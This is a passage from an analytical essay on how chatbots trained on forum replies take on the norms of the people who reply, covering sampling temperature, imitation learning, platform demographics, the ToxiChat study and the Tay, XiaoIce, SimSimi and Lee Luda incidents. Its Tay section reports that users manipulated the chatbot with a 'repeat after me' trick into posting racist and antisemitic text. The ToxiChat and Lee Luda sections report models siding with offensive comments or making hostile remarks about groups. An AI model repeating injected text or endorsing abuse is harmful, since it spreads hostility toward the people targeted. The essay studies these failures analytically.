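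| Group C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| **Mixture** | | **32%** | **27%** | **41%** |

The figure for joining in, for example, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32. A model that has learned the mixture perfectly and samples its replies from it will join in about a third of the time, object a little less often, and otherwise ignore the insult.

Most systems adjust the mixture before drawing from it, using a setting called temperature that controls how strongly the model favors its most probable reply. In the usual method, the system raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the mixture unchanged. At 0.5, the model ignores the insult 49 percent of the time, and at 0.1 it does so 91 percent of the time. At zero it always ignores the insult, so a user couldn't tell from its replies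 that 59 percent of the replies in its corpus did something else.

Only group C, the smallest of the three, has ignoring as its favorite reply. If each group voted only for its favorite, joining in would win with 50 percent. Ignoring comes out ahead because the mixture adds up everyone's probabilities for every reply, and ignoring is the second choice of both A and B.

The context can change this result. Suppose the insult appears in the kind of thread that attracts group A, so that A's weight rises to 80 percent and B and C have 10 percent each. The mixture is now 43 percent joining in, 16 percent objecting and 41 percent ignoring. At a temperature of 1, the model joins in 43 percent of the time instead of 32, but at zero it goes from never joining in to always joining in. If B and C split the remaining weight equally, this switch happens when A's weight passes 75 percent. Someone testing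 the model at zero on a few prompts could conclude that it is harmless or that it is abusive, depending on whether those prompts put A's weight below or above that threshold.

A retrieval-based chatbot would instead answer the same insult with a stored reply. If its store holds 100 equally similar insults with replies in the same proportions (32 join in, 27 object and 41 ignore the insult), and it picks one at random, it will match the mixture. If it always returns the reply to the closest match, its conduct depends on what one person wrote under one similar insult. A small change in the wording of the new insult can lead to a different match and so to a different person's norms.

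Ranking also affects which replies a system gives. The Weibo system ranked candidate replies partly by how closely their words were related to those in the message. A reply that ignores an insult may have little to do with it, so this kind of ranking would probably favor replies that join in or object. A program that compares whole conversations, as Cleverbot does, will tend to match a thread full of group A's remarks with other threads full of group A's remarks.

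Some robots also look up past demonstrations while they work. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, built a system that finds the recorded situations most like the current one, predicts an action from each, and combines the predictions. It performed 15 to 46 percent better than standard behavior cloning, though they warn that naively averaging across similar situations can blur distinct actions together. A chatbot has to choose between two people's sentences because it can't average them.

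### Changing speakers in the middle

A chatbot that looks only at the latest message may take each reply from a different person. No human would then have produced the whole conversation, even though humans wrote all the replies.

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, show that a model imitating more than one demonstrator can perform much worse than the demonstrators themselves. They trained two programs to reach the corner of a ten-by-ten grid and to be hard to copy. The programs lost one point for every step. One of the two controlled each trip from start to finish, and they lost an average of 15.27 points per trip, compared with 9 for the best possible route. A clone trained on a million steps from both programs lost 45.18 points.

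The clone had learned the right mixture of moves for each square. But its input was only the square, not which program had been moving, so in effect it chose again at every step which program to imitate. Each program's detours made sense as part of its own route but were ruinous when combined with the other's. This is close to a worst case, since ordinary demonstrators don't set out to sabotage their imitators. But it shows that a clone can match the correct mixture at every step and still behave worse than any demonstrator.

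Language models have a defense the clone lacked, because they can infer who is speaking from the conversation so far. Andreas's small network similarly inferred who had written the text in its artificial encyclopedia.

### Low temperature as a vote

In some tasks, pooling many people produces something better than any of them. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. (A higher rating means a stronger player.)

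The researchers then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and varied the temperature. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it had learned from.

Zhang and colleagues also proved two results that explain the role of temperature. In their setting, a model that samples from an equal mixture of people can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. But if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best person, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature. They describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the people imitated, though the winning answer needs only more probability than any other answer, not more than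 half.

The vote helps when players make different mistakes. Two weak players might face the same position, and each might find the right move 45 percent of the time and blunder the other 55 percent, but with a different blunder. A model that imitates both equally gives the right move a 45 percent probability and each blunder 27.5 percent, so at temperature zero it always plays the right move.

The gains in real games came mostly from a few decisive positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. At the lower temperature, the model capped at 1000 found Stockfish's preferred move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and the vote removes many of those mistakes.

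A vote among many people can only remove mistakes that they don't share. Zhang and colleagues found that chess players' moves in common positions varied least in the group with ratings capped at 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way. If the stronger players tend to miss the same ideas, a vote among them will miss those ideas too.

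Abreu and colleagues tested the same principle on factual knowledge. They replaced the names in a large collection of linked facts with fictional ones, then created simulated experts who each knew some facts correctly and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature zero. The experts' errors were spread across many different answers, so the correct answer was usually the most common one, even when only a fifth of the experts gave it. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

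As Abreu and colleagues point out, real people often share misconceptions, and a vote then confirms the misconception. They describe another way for a model to do well, which is to rely on the right people for each topic. It works if people write more about what they know than about what they don't, because the context then gives knowledgeable authors more weight. For two experts, a and b, they show that beating both requires the following quantity to be positive on average over the test questions:

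(quality of a − quality of b) × (weight of a − weight of b)

In other words, the people who are better at answering a question must also be more likely to answer it. Lawyers may meet this condition for legal questions, but it is less clear that the people who respond to insults most often respond best.

### Voting where there is no best move

These results all depend on a score. A chess move makes winning more or less likely whoever plays it, and a claim about a fictional country is true or false in the simulation. The demonstrators' differences can be called errors only because there is a score, and the vote works because the demonstrators err in different directions from the same right answer.

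Groups A, B and C disagree about the right reply, rather than aiming for the same one and sometimes missing. Members of A who join in may think that insults are part of the fun, while members of B think that bystanders have a duty to step in. When a model at temperature zero ignores the insult, it does so because that reply has the most combined probability, even though two of the groups would usually have preferred something else.

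Changing how much each group contributes affects chess and norms differently. If weak players contributed ten times as many chess games, their blunders would still be spread across different moves, and in many positions the best move would remain the most probable one. The extra games also would not change which move was best. The outcome of a vote on norms depends on who is counted and how heavily. With the insult, moving A's share past 75 percent reverses the outcome, and no further fact about the forum makes one set of shares the correct one.

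Some disagreement about how to behave, however, does come from error. People misread a joke as an insult, reply in anger, or fail to notice that the target is upset. If most of A's members would object after a moment's thought, their joining in is a lapse, and a low temperature may filter out lapses just as it filters out blunders. Someone who believes in moral truths could go further and treat every group as an imperfect judge of them.

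Even then, the vote is reliable only if the judges' errors are largely independent, and people on a forum learn its norms from each other. If a thousand members picked up the same bad habit from the same thread, their agreement is closer to one mistake copied a thousand times than to a thousand separate opinions. Majority answers to connected questions can also contradict one another in ways no sensible judge would accept.

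### Common phrasings and bland replies

The calculation for the insult treated each kind of response as a single reply, but people can word an objection in many different ways. A system that picks the most probable reply favors wordings that many people share, regardless of what they mean by them.

Neural dialogue models in the mid-2010s were notorious for answering many different messages with "I don't know" or something equally empty. Suppose someone asks what film to watch. Ninety-seven percent of the people who reply recommend one, but they name hundreds of different films, and no single recommendation makes up more than 2 percent of replies. The other 3 percent write "I don't know", which is then the most probable reply, even though almost everyone did know. Longer replies are at a further disadvantage, because each extra word can only lower a reply's probability.

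Developers responded by picking replies at random from the more probable candidates, or by scoring the candidates on other qualities, as Google did with LaMDA. Today's assistants rarely fall back on "I don't know" this way.

The same effect can distort norms. Suppose half of the replies that join in with the insult are just "lol", while each person who objects or ignores it words their reply differently. In the original mixture, "lol" then has a probability of 16 percent, far more than any other reply. The most probable single reply is therefore to laugh at the insult, even though ignoring it is still the most common kind of response. Real systems usually choose one word at a time, so they don't always find the most probable complete reply, but they also favor stock phrases at low temperatures. On a forum where people mock in stock phrases and object in their own words, this would make the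 model more hostile than the people it learned from.

### When a model's own words become its context

People wrote every earlier turn of the conversations in the corpus. When the model is in use, it has written some of the earlier turns itself, and it uses them as evidence about who is speaking.

Suppose the model draws its first reply to the insult from the original mixture and happens to join in. Group A writes most such replies, so A's weight rises from 50 to 78 percent. If the insults continue, the most likely next reply is to join in again, at 42.5 percent, just ahead of ignoring at 41.6 percent. If the model had objected instead, B's weight would have risen to 67 percent and objecting would have become the most likely next reply, at 45 percent. One random choice at the start can therefore set the tone of the conversation. A perfect imitator would behave this way too, because people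 who join in once are more likely to do so again.

Real models also make errors, and errors can build on each other. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound. If a cloned system makes a mistake with probability ε in situations that the demonstrator would encounter, then over T steps it may make as many as

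T² × ε

mistakes. It has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can take it into situations that no demonstrator was ever in, where it may get every remaining step wrong. With one error per 10,000 steps and a task of 100 steps, the bound is one mistake per attempt. If errors didn't compound, there would be one mistake in every hundred attempts.

For a long time, this bound seemed to be the price of simple imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the price is often lower. Their analysis applies to the logarithmic penalty that language models use, and it compares whole sequences instead of adding up errors step by step. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model is capable of representing that behavior exactly, the shortfall in performance is at most proportional to

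R × log(N) / n

Here R is the range of possible total scores, N is the number of policies the training procedure chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task enters the formula only through its effect on R and N.

A mixture of authors doesn't meet the first condition, because different people answer the same message differently. Foster and colleagues found that when demonstrators are unpredictable, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step can earn points, the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the task's length. In their experiments, however, greater length did not make imitation worse in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, and it made little difference in a simplified test of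 text generation, although those results were less clear.

The condition that the model can represent its source exactly is also doubtful for language. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when it fails, for example when a model of limited capacity learns from all the text on the internet. Errors then compound again, and next-word training can end up much further from the source than the best model available to it, by a factor that grows with the length of the text. They proved that, in the worst case, every training objective that adds up a separate penalty for each word has this problem. Other methods could avoid it in principle, but the known ones require too much computation to be practical. These results limit what anyone can guarantee, but they don't show how far a typical conversation drifts. A larger model can presumably represent its source more closely.

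Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The system acts on its own, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add those answers to the data and train again. The system learns how to recover from its own mistakes. If mistakes are easy to recover from, their number grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, found that such corrections can beat plain cloning when researchers measure the expert's effort by the number of individual answers. In several simulated walking and running tasks, their method matched or outperformed cloning with half as many expert answers.

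One way to correct a chatbot would be to show people a conversation that has turned nasty and ask what they would say next. Ross and colleagues could assume a single expert, such as a skilled player in a racing game, but a chatbot's developer has to decide whether to ask someone from group A, B or C. The developer makes this choice directly, whereas before it was determined by each group's weight in the corpus.

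### Learning from people of unequal skill

A model can also imitate the whole crowd but give more weight to the demonstrators who are good at the task. Several methods do this without anyone rating the demonstrators beforehand.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that there is one best policy and that each demonstrator follows it more or less closely. Someone with an expertise of 1 in a given situation acts exactly as the best policy would, and someone with an expertise of 0 chooses at random:

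p(action) = ρ × best policy(action) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

In this formula, ρ is the demonstrator's expertise. The program is given the identity of each demonstrator. It searches for the best policy and the expertise scores that together make all the recorded actions most probable. Each person's expertise can vary by situation, so the program can learn openings from one chess player and endgames from another. On robot control, simple grid tasks and chess endgames, the method outperformed the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 percent on average.

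Fitting this formula to the three groups' replies, with one expertise score per group, gives a "best policy" that splits almost evenly between joining in and ignoring the insult. Group A receives the highest score, C a lower one, and B zero, which means the formula treats B's replies as random. They aren't random, since B's members object to the insult six times out of ten. They follow a different norm from the other groups, and the formula can represent only one norm.

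In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that poor behavior is random. They suppose instead that every demonstrator mixes a consistent good way of acting with a consistent worse one, in different proportions. Their program learns to tell the two apart by predicting which demonstrator produced each action. In tests on simulated walking and swimming robots, six demonstrators behaved well between 10 and 90 percent of the time. The program estimated these proportions almost perfectly, and the robots it trained earned at least twice the reward of those trained with other methods that had no access to the true labels.

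But the program sometimes reverses its labels and rates the worst demonstrators as the best, because it finds two kinds of behavior in the data but nothing that shows which is good. Pan and colleagues fix this by asking an expert to check five of the labels and reversing every label if most of those five are wrong. Checking a single label worked about as well.

Judging a walking robot is easy because anyone can see whether it falls over, but replies to an insult are harder to judge. A member of group A and a member of group B could look at the same five replies and give opposite answers, and the program would reverse its rating of everyone in the corpus depending on whose answers it received.

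## Who posts, and who replies

The majority view depends on the claim that the people who write most of a corpus differ from everyone else. They could differ because some people write a great deal on a forum while others never visit it. They could also differ because only a few of the people who read a message reply to it, and dialogue models learn from those replies.

### Who uses Reddit and X

Between January and June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults which social media platforms they ever use. The table shows the results for Reddit and X (formerly Twitter), next to the 2021 results for Reddit from Pew's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*.

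| Share who ever use the platform | Reddit, 2021 | Reddit, 2026 | X, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 25% | 18% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 36% | 40% | 31% |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 22% | 35% | 20% |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Ages 65 and over | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Men | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| Women | 12% | 23% | 14% |
| High school or less | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Some college | 20% | 27% | 20% |
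| College graduates | 26% | 36% | 22% |
| Republicans and leaners | no figure | 20% | 20% |
| Democrats and leaners | no figure | 32% | 19% |

Interviewers asked the 2021 questions by phone, while people in 2026 could answer online, by mail or by phone, so small differences between the years may come from the change in method.

Bender and colleagues relied on a 2016 survey in which Reddit's American users were mostly young and mostly male, but that survey is now out of date. Assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population, about 66 percent of Reddit's American users were male in 2021 and about 54 percent in 2026. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population but roughly a third of Reddit's users. The education gap has hardly changed, and college graduates are still about three times as likely to use Reddit as people with a high school education or less.

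Reddit's users also lean Democratic. Assuming the two parties are equal in size, about 62 percent of its partisan users are on the Democratic side. An older Pew Research Center analysis, from around 2016, found that 47 percent of people who got news on Reddit called themselves liberal, compared with 24 percent of all adults.

The politics of a platform's users can change quickly. In 2023, 26 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans used X. By 2025 the figures were 19 and 24 percent (Gottfried and Park, 2025, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*), and in the 2026 survey the two parties were almost level. Two corpora from the same site could therefore come from politically different groups if developers collected them two years apart. Earlier users' comments stay online, however, so a developer who collects Reddit's whole history still gets many comments from the years when most users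 were young men.

These surveys also cover less than half of Reddit's audience. In the third quarter of 2025, 51.6 million of its 116 million daily visitors were in the United States, according to The Desk's *Reddit stock pops after bright Q3 earnings report* (2025).

Many people belong to no online community. *Online Community and Connection in America* (Anderson, 2026) reports that nearly four in ten American adults belong to one, as do about half of those under 30. About a third of Americans have left one, but this figure can't show how many left because of harassment, the cause that Bender and colleagues emphasize.

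### How much each person writes

The survey question counts someone who occasionally reads a thread the same as someone who comments every day. More active users can be a more lopsided group than users overall. In 2026, men were 1.6 times as likely as women to use X at all. In a 2025 survey that Gottfried and Park report, men were 2.5 times as likely to use it daily (15 percent against 6 percent).

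Most of Reddit's weekly visitors don't come every day. Reddit (2026) told investors that it reached over half a billion people a week and more than 130 million a day, so only about a quarter of the week's visitors use the site on a typical day. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) describes a fall in visits from search engines that could cut the daily number by a tenth or more by the end of the year. People who follow a search link to read one answer probably write very little, so Reddit could lose many of them without much change in the text that developers collect.

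When a few people write most of a forum's comments, an opinion can be much more common in the comments than among the members. Imagine a forum with 1,000 members and 1,000 comments. Eight hundred members only read, 190 write two comments each, and ten write 62 each. Two hundred members think that beginners' questions waste everyone's time: 156 of the readers, 38 of the occasional writers and six of the ten heavy writers. If members write in line with their opinions, 20 percent of the members hold this view, but about 45 percent of the comments support it.

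Four people account for the whole difference. If only two of the heavy writers held the opinion, and four more of the readers did, its share of the comments would be exactly 20 percent. The general formula is:

average comment − average member = r × s × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of members who hold the opinion, and r is the correlation between holding it and how much a member writes. The term s measures how unevenly members write, and equals the standard deviation of comments per member divided by the mean. In this forum s is about 6.2, so a correlation of only 0.1 produces the gap of 25 percentage points. In the extreme case where only the ten heavy writers hold an opinion, 1 percent of members and 62 percent of comments support it.

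Uneven writing makes the result depend heavily on a few people, though it doesn't by itself favor any opinion, since the gap is zero when r is zero. These 1,000 comments are about as informative about opinion as one comment each from 26 people, by the usual formula for samples with unequal weights. Even if heavy writers were no different from anyone else on average, chance would typically move the average comment about eight points away from the average member.

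The 62 to 38 split between the parties on Reddit looks small compared with effects of this size. The majority view on a forum therefore depends less on who visits than on whether its heaviest writers think differently from the rest, and surveys of the audience can't show whether they do.

It also matters how many people write the hostile comments. Suppose 5 percent of the comments in the imagined forum are insults. Fifty members may each have lost their temper once, or one member may have written all fifty insults, and a model might learn different things in each case. A single persistent account probably has a recognizable style and favorite targets, so a model could learn it as a separate kind of speaker, which fits the repertoire view. If the insults come from fifty people who are otherwise polite, a model could instead learn that ordinary members occasionally insult each other.

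### Replies to offensive comments

People also choose which comments to answer. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied how people and chatbots respond when someone on Reddit writes something offensive. Their dataset, ToxiChat, contains 2,000 threads from May to October 2019, each with a title, a post and some of the comments that followed.

ToxiChat is much more hostile than Reddit as a whole because of how the researchers chose its threads. Offensive comments are rare in a random sample, so they drew only half of the threads at random and chose the other half because a classifier had rated the last comment as offensive. Half of all the threads came from ten communities with many offensive comments, including r/MensRights, r/atheism and r/unpopularopinion.

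The researchers then had two models add a reply to each thread. DialoGPT was trained on 147 million Reddit comment threads. For GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the text as a conversation between several people on Reddit. Five paid workers read each thread and judged whether each comment was toxic, rude or disrespectful toward a person or group. They also marked whether each reply agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral toward each earlier comment. A reply counted as agreeing if at least two of the five workers said it did.

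People's replies agreed with offensive comments 42 percent of the time and with safe comments 13 percent of the time. DialoGPT and GPT-3 showed the same pattern, but less strongly than people. They were almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones, while people were more than three times as likely. However, the workers found about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies and an eighth of GPT-3's implausible, and a reply that makes no sense is unlikely to express agreement.

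The workers agreed on stance only slightly more often than chance would predict. Any two of them gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, but because most replies are neutral, they would have matched about 81 percent of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It was 0.22 for stance and 0.42 for offensiveness.

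Baheti and colleagues therefore compared the combined labels with one trained annotator's careful reading of 40 threads. The two matched closely, scoring 0.94 out of 1 for stance, though 40 threads is a small sample. Random mistakes would usually make the gap between offensive and safe comments look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created it. But a shared bias could have, for example if workers tended to read a vague reply to an insult as agreeing with it.

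The researchers also trained classifiers on their labels and ran them on 5 million threads. In every month of a six-month period, Reddit users agreed about three times as often with offensive comments as with safe ones. This makes it less likely that the result was due to an unusual sample of 2,000 threads. It is a weaker check on the labels, because classifiers trained on them would reproduce any bias the workers had. The stance classifier was also poor at recognizing agreement. The researchers counted only its more confident judgments, and about 27 percent of replies to offensive comments were left unclassified, compared with 9 percent of replies to safe ones.

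### Why the people who object may be missing

Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it, so the replies come from the few readers who approve of it.

How strong this hesitation would have to be depends on how many readers agree with offensive comments. Suppose that 13 percent do, the same share as for safe comments, and that everyone is equally likely to answer a safe comment. For 42 percent of the replies to an offensive comment to agree with it, readers who agree must then be almost five times as likely to reply as other readers. If only 5 percent of readers agree with the offensive comment, they must be about fourteen times as likely to reply.

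Ratios like these are plausible, since objecting to a stranger online takes effort and can attract further insults. But the study observed only people who replied, so it couldn't test this explanation directly. The readers of a hostile comment may instead agree with it more than the public would. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) found that the values members express differ widely across 11,616 Reddit communities, and people who post insults may choose communities that welcome them. A simpler possibility is that offensive comments usually state an opinion, while many safe comments are questions or information that give a reader nothing to agree with. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people who read a thread without replying what they thought of it.

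People who read a post without replying leave no text for a model to learn from. If 99 readers out of 100 ignore an insult and one laughs at it, the only reaction in the corpus is the laugh. A chatbot has to answer whatever a user writes, and it learns how to respond from the minority who replied, even when most people would have said nothing.

Disagreement was scarce throughout the data. Across ToxiChat, agreeing replies outnumbered disagreeing ones by about four to one. When the researchers searched the 5 million threads for clear cases of disagreement, their classifier found only about 10,000. The classifier was bad at detecting disagreement, so the true number is probably higher, but a model trained on these threads would still be trained on far fewer objections than expressions of support.

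### What removing offensive phrases did

DialoGPT's developers had tried to prevent this kind of behavior by discarding every training thread that contained any phrase on a list of offensive phrases. Baheti and colleagues saw some of the effect when they checked offensive replies against a separate list of 378 swear words and other offensive terms. These terms appeared in 66 percent of the offensive replies that people wrote and 40 percent of GPT-3's, but only 3.35 percent of DialoGPT's, or about six of its 179.

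The filter evidently made DialoGPT's language cleaner. It may also have made the model less offensive overall, since GPT-3 produced 389 offensive replies to the same 2,000 threads. But the two models also differ in size and in most of their training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

DialoGPT still agreed with offensive comments, because agreeing seldom requires an offensive word. The annotation instructions include a thread in which someone calls Alabama a garbage state and a chatbot answers "No surprises there." A filter based on a word list would miss that reply, though it endorses the insult. Discarding whole threads that contain a listed word could even make the problem worse, because it also removes replies that explain what is wrong with a slur. The researchers didn't measure how often such replies were removed.

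### Attempts to correct the models

Baheti and colleagues tried two ways of changing DialoGPT's behavior, both starting from about 250,000 threads that their classifiers had labeled. In the simpler method, they trained the model further on only safe replies, or on only replies that were both safe and neutral. In the other, they put a label such as "safe" or "offensive" in front of every training reply, then gave the model the "safe" label whenever it had to answer.

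The researchers left disagreeing replies out of this training because they had found so few. Without examples of people objecting, these methods could at best teach the models to stay neutral when someone writes an insult.

Two annotators judged replies to 250 offensive threads and agreed with each other much more than the paid workers had. The table includes Blender, a Facebook chatbot trained on 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then on 5,000 polite conversations between crowdworkers.

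| | Agrees | Disagrees | Neutral | Offensive | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, unchanged | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 26.0% | 65.2% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on safe, neutral replies | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% | 18.4% | 77.2% |
| DialoGPT, with safe and neutral labels | 21.6% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| Blender | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 13.6% | 91.2% |

Further training on safe, neutral replies worked best, reducing offensive replies by 29 percent and agreement by 19 percent. But the fall in agreement was ten replies out of 250, which could easily be chance. The labels made almost no difference to agreement.

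Blender was the least offensive of the four but agreed with offensive comments the most. It often opened with a phrase like "I know right?" and continued sympathetically, whatever the user had said. In one example, a user complains that women on dating sites don't really want relationships, and Blender adds that they just want to hook up. Similarly, in an automatic evaluation on 500 offensive threads, training DialoGPT on safe replies without also requiring neutrality cut its offensive replies from about 30 to 16 percent but raised its agreement from about 14 to 18 percent. Going along with what the other person says is a norm of polite conversation, and a model that learns it from friendly chats may apply it to insults as well.

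Two other differences between the systems make the result for Blender harder to interpret. More of its replies made sense, so more of them could take a side. It agreed 1.8 times as often as it disagreed, while the ratio for the unchanged DialoGPT was almost three. Blender also searched for the most probable complete reply, while the other models drew words partly at random. Such a search favors stock phrases like "I know right?", so some of Blender's agreement may have come from how it chose its replies.

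DialoGPT, GPT-3 and Blender date from 2020 and 2021, when post-training was a much smaller part of building a chatbot, so their rates of agreement are no guide to how often an assistant in 2026 would agree with an insult.

### What this means for the majority and repertoire views

The study supports the majority view's basic claim that a model trained on forum replies picks up the habits of the people who wrote them. But the relevant majority is the majority of people who reply, rather than of everyone on the forum. DialoGPT learned how to respond to insults from people who answer them, and they may be a small and unusual part of the forum. A developer could add posts from thousands of kinder people to the corpus without changing those responses much, if the new people also leave insults unanswered.

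When people replied to offensive comments, 58 percent of their replies didn't agree with the comment. DialoGPT and GPT-3 both agreed more often with offensive comments than with safe ones, so the context changed how they responded. The simplest version of the majority view predicts instead that a model would always give the most common kind of response, which would have been neutral for both offensive and safe comments.

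Someone who holds the repertoire view would expect this, but a simple table of frequencies would also produce it. A model could learn that agreement often follows an insult without learning anything about the people who agree. The researchers also told GPT-3 in its prompt that it was continuing a conversation on Reddit, so when it sided with an insult, it may have been accurately imitating a Reddit thread.

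A clearer test would place the same insult at the end of two threads, one where members have been objecting to insults and one where they have been trading them. If the model agrees with the insult more in the hostile thread, it is responding to the earlier posts as well as the insult. If it also adopts the hostile members' other opinions, including some that nobody in the thread has mentioned, it has probably learned what kind of person trades insults. The repertoire view would explain that result better than a table of frequencies would.

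## How platforms, votes and moderators shape the record

In March 2016, Microsoft was running two chatbots that had learned to talk from people online. XiaoIce had been available in China for almost two years and had about 40 million users. Tay, which imitated a 19-year-old American, appeared on Twitter on March 23, and Microsoft withdrew it 16 hours later. By then it had sent over 96,000 tweets, some of them racist, sexist or antisemitic. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users.

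The two chatbots differed in too many ways for the contrast to show which difference mattered. One difference is that platforms and censors in China control what people write much more tightly than Twitter did, which is why the contrast looks like strong support for the gatekeeper view.

### XiaoIce and Tay

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) is a detailed account from Microsoft of a later version of XiaoIce than the one running in 2016. It describes how the developers collected pairs of messages and replies from social networks, public forums, bulletin boards and news comments. Software labeled each pair for features such as topic and emotion. The developers then kept only the pairs whose replies suited XiaoIce's character, and removed personal information and inappropriate content.

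Microsoft based XiaoIce's character on a selected group of users rather than on the average user. It examined the conversations of millions of people and marked each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied others or made inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so the developers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny.

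Human raters provided a further screen by scoring possible replies from 0 to 2. If a user said they had failed an exam, telling them not to worry and to try again scored 1, while joking that at least they no longer had to wonder whether they could pass scored 2. Replies likely to drive the conversation forward got the top score because Microsoft measured XiaoIce's success by how long people kept talking to it. XiaoIce could answer messages containing improper content with replies an editor had written in advance.

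By May 2018, Microsoft had also collected more than 30 billion pairs from XiaoIce's own conversations, and these supplied 70 percent of its replies. Screening earlier replies therefore affected the text available for later ones. Still, the screening didn't make XiaoIce always polite. In one published conversation, a user calls it shameless and it answers that it is not as shameless as the user.

Much less is known about Tay. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Microsoft built it from anonymized public data and material by professional comedians, and gave it prepared answers on some sensitive topics, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Microsoft declined to tell NPR (2016) how it had written Tay's algorithm. In its apology, the company admitted a "critical oversight" but didn't explain what it was, Fortune (2016) noted.

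Some of Tay's offensive tweets involved no learning. Users discovered that Tay would post any words they gave it after the phrase "repeat after me" (Walker, 2016). But Tay was also supposed to learn from its conversations, and it produced some offensive replies without this trick. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up". Without Microsoft's records, outsiders can't tell whether Tay learned this answer from users that day or put it together from its original data.

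Many news stories described Tay as a mirror of online conversation. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Tale of Two Chatbots* objects that these stories ignored the people who had deliberately corrupted Tay. This is a good objection, because the attackers were a tiny part of Twitter but a large part of Tay's conversations. Even a chatbot that imitated those conversations perfectly would have given a distorted picture of the site. Still, the incident illustrates the majority view in an extreme form, since a few people changed Tay's behavior by sending it many messages in a short time.

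The Markkula Center also quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suggested that Chinese censorship might have protected XiaoIce. Censors would delete many of the messages that could corrupt a chatbot, and users hold back for fear of losing their accounts. Other explanations are also plausible. Many people talked to XiaoIce in messaging apps such as WeChat, while Tay replied in public, where its attackers could show off the results. The two chatbots spoke different languages to different kinds of users. Microsoft had had nearly two years to improve XiaoIce, and there is no report of a similar attack on it.

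Japan could have provided a useful comparison, because Microsoft released a version of XiaoIce there in 2015 and Japan has no censorship system like China's. But Zhou and colleagues report how many people used the chatbot and how long they talked, not how often its replies were offensive in each country.

### Chatbots taught by users or trained on private messages

The Korean chatbot SimSimi, which dates from 2002, gave its users even more influence than Tay did, because they could teach it by entering a message and the reply it should give. Microsoft's developers used SimSimi as a benchmark for the first version of XiaoIce.

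Thailand blocked SimSimi in 2012 after users taught it to swear and to criticize leading politicians. The service was suspended in April 2018 in Brazil, where it was popular with children, after complaints about sexual language, bullying and death threats. Its developer called the suspension inevitable.

A taught reply is poor evidence of how people talk, because the person who taught it may never have said it to anyone and may just think it would be funny coming from a chatbot. One person's answer can also reach thousands of others. The two countries objected to different things. Death threats to children would be unacceptable almost anywhere, but criticism of politicians is an ordinary part of conversation in many countries.

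Lee Luda, a chatbot that the South Korean company ScatterLab released in December 2020, learned from private chats that no platform had moderated and no strangers had voted on. Its character was a 20-year-old student. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that ScatterLab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, who had uploaded their chats to the company's other apps, mainly to have their relationships analyzed. Lee Luda drew its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties.

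Within weeks, users were sharing Lee Luda's hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people. ScatterLab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021, and the regulator fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for misusing the messages.

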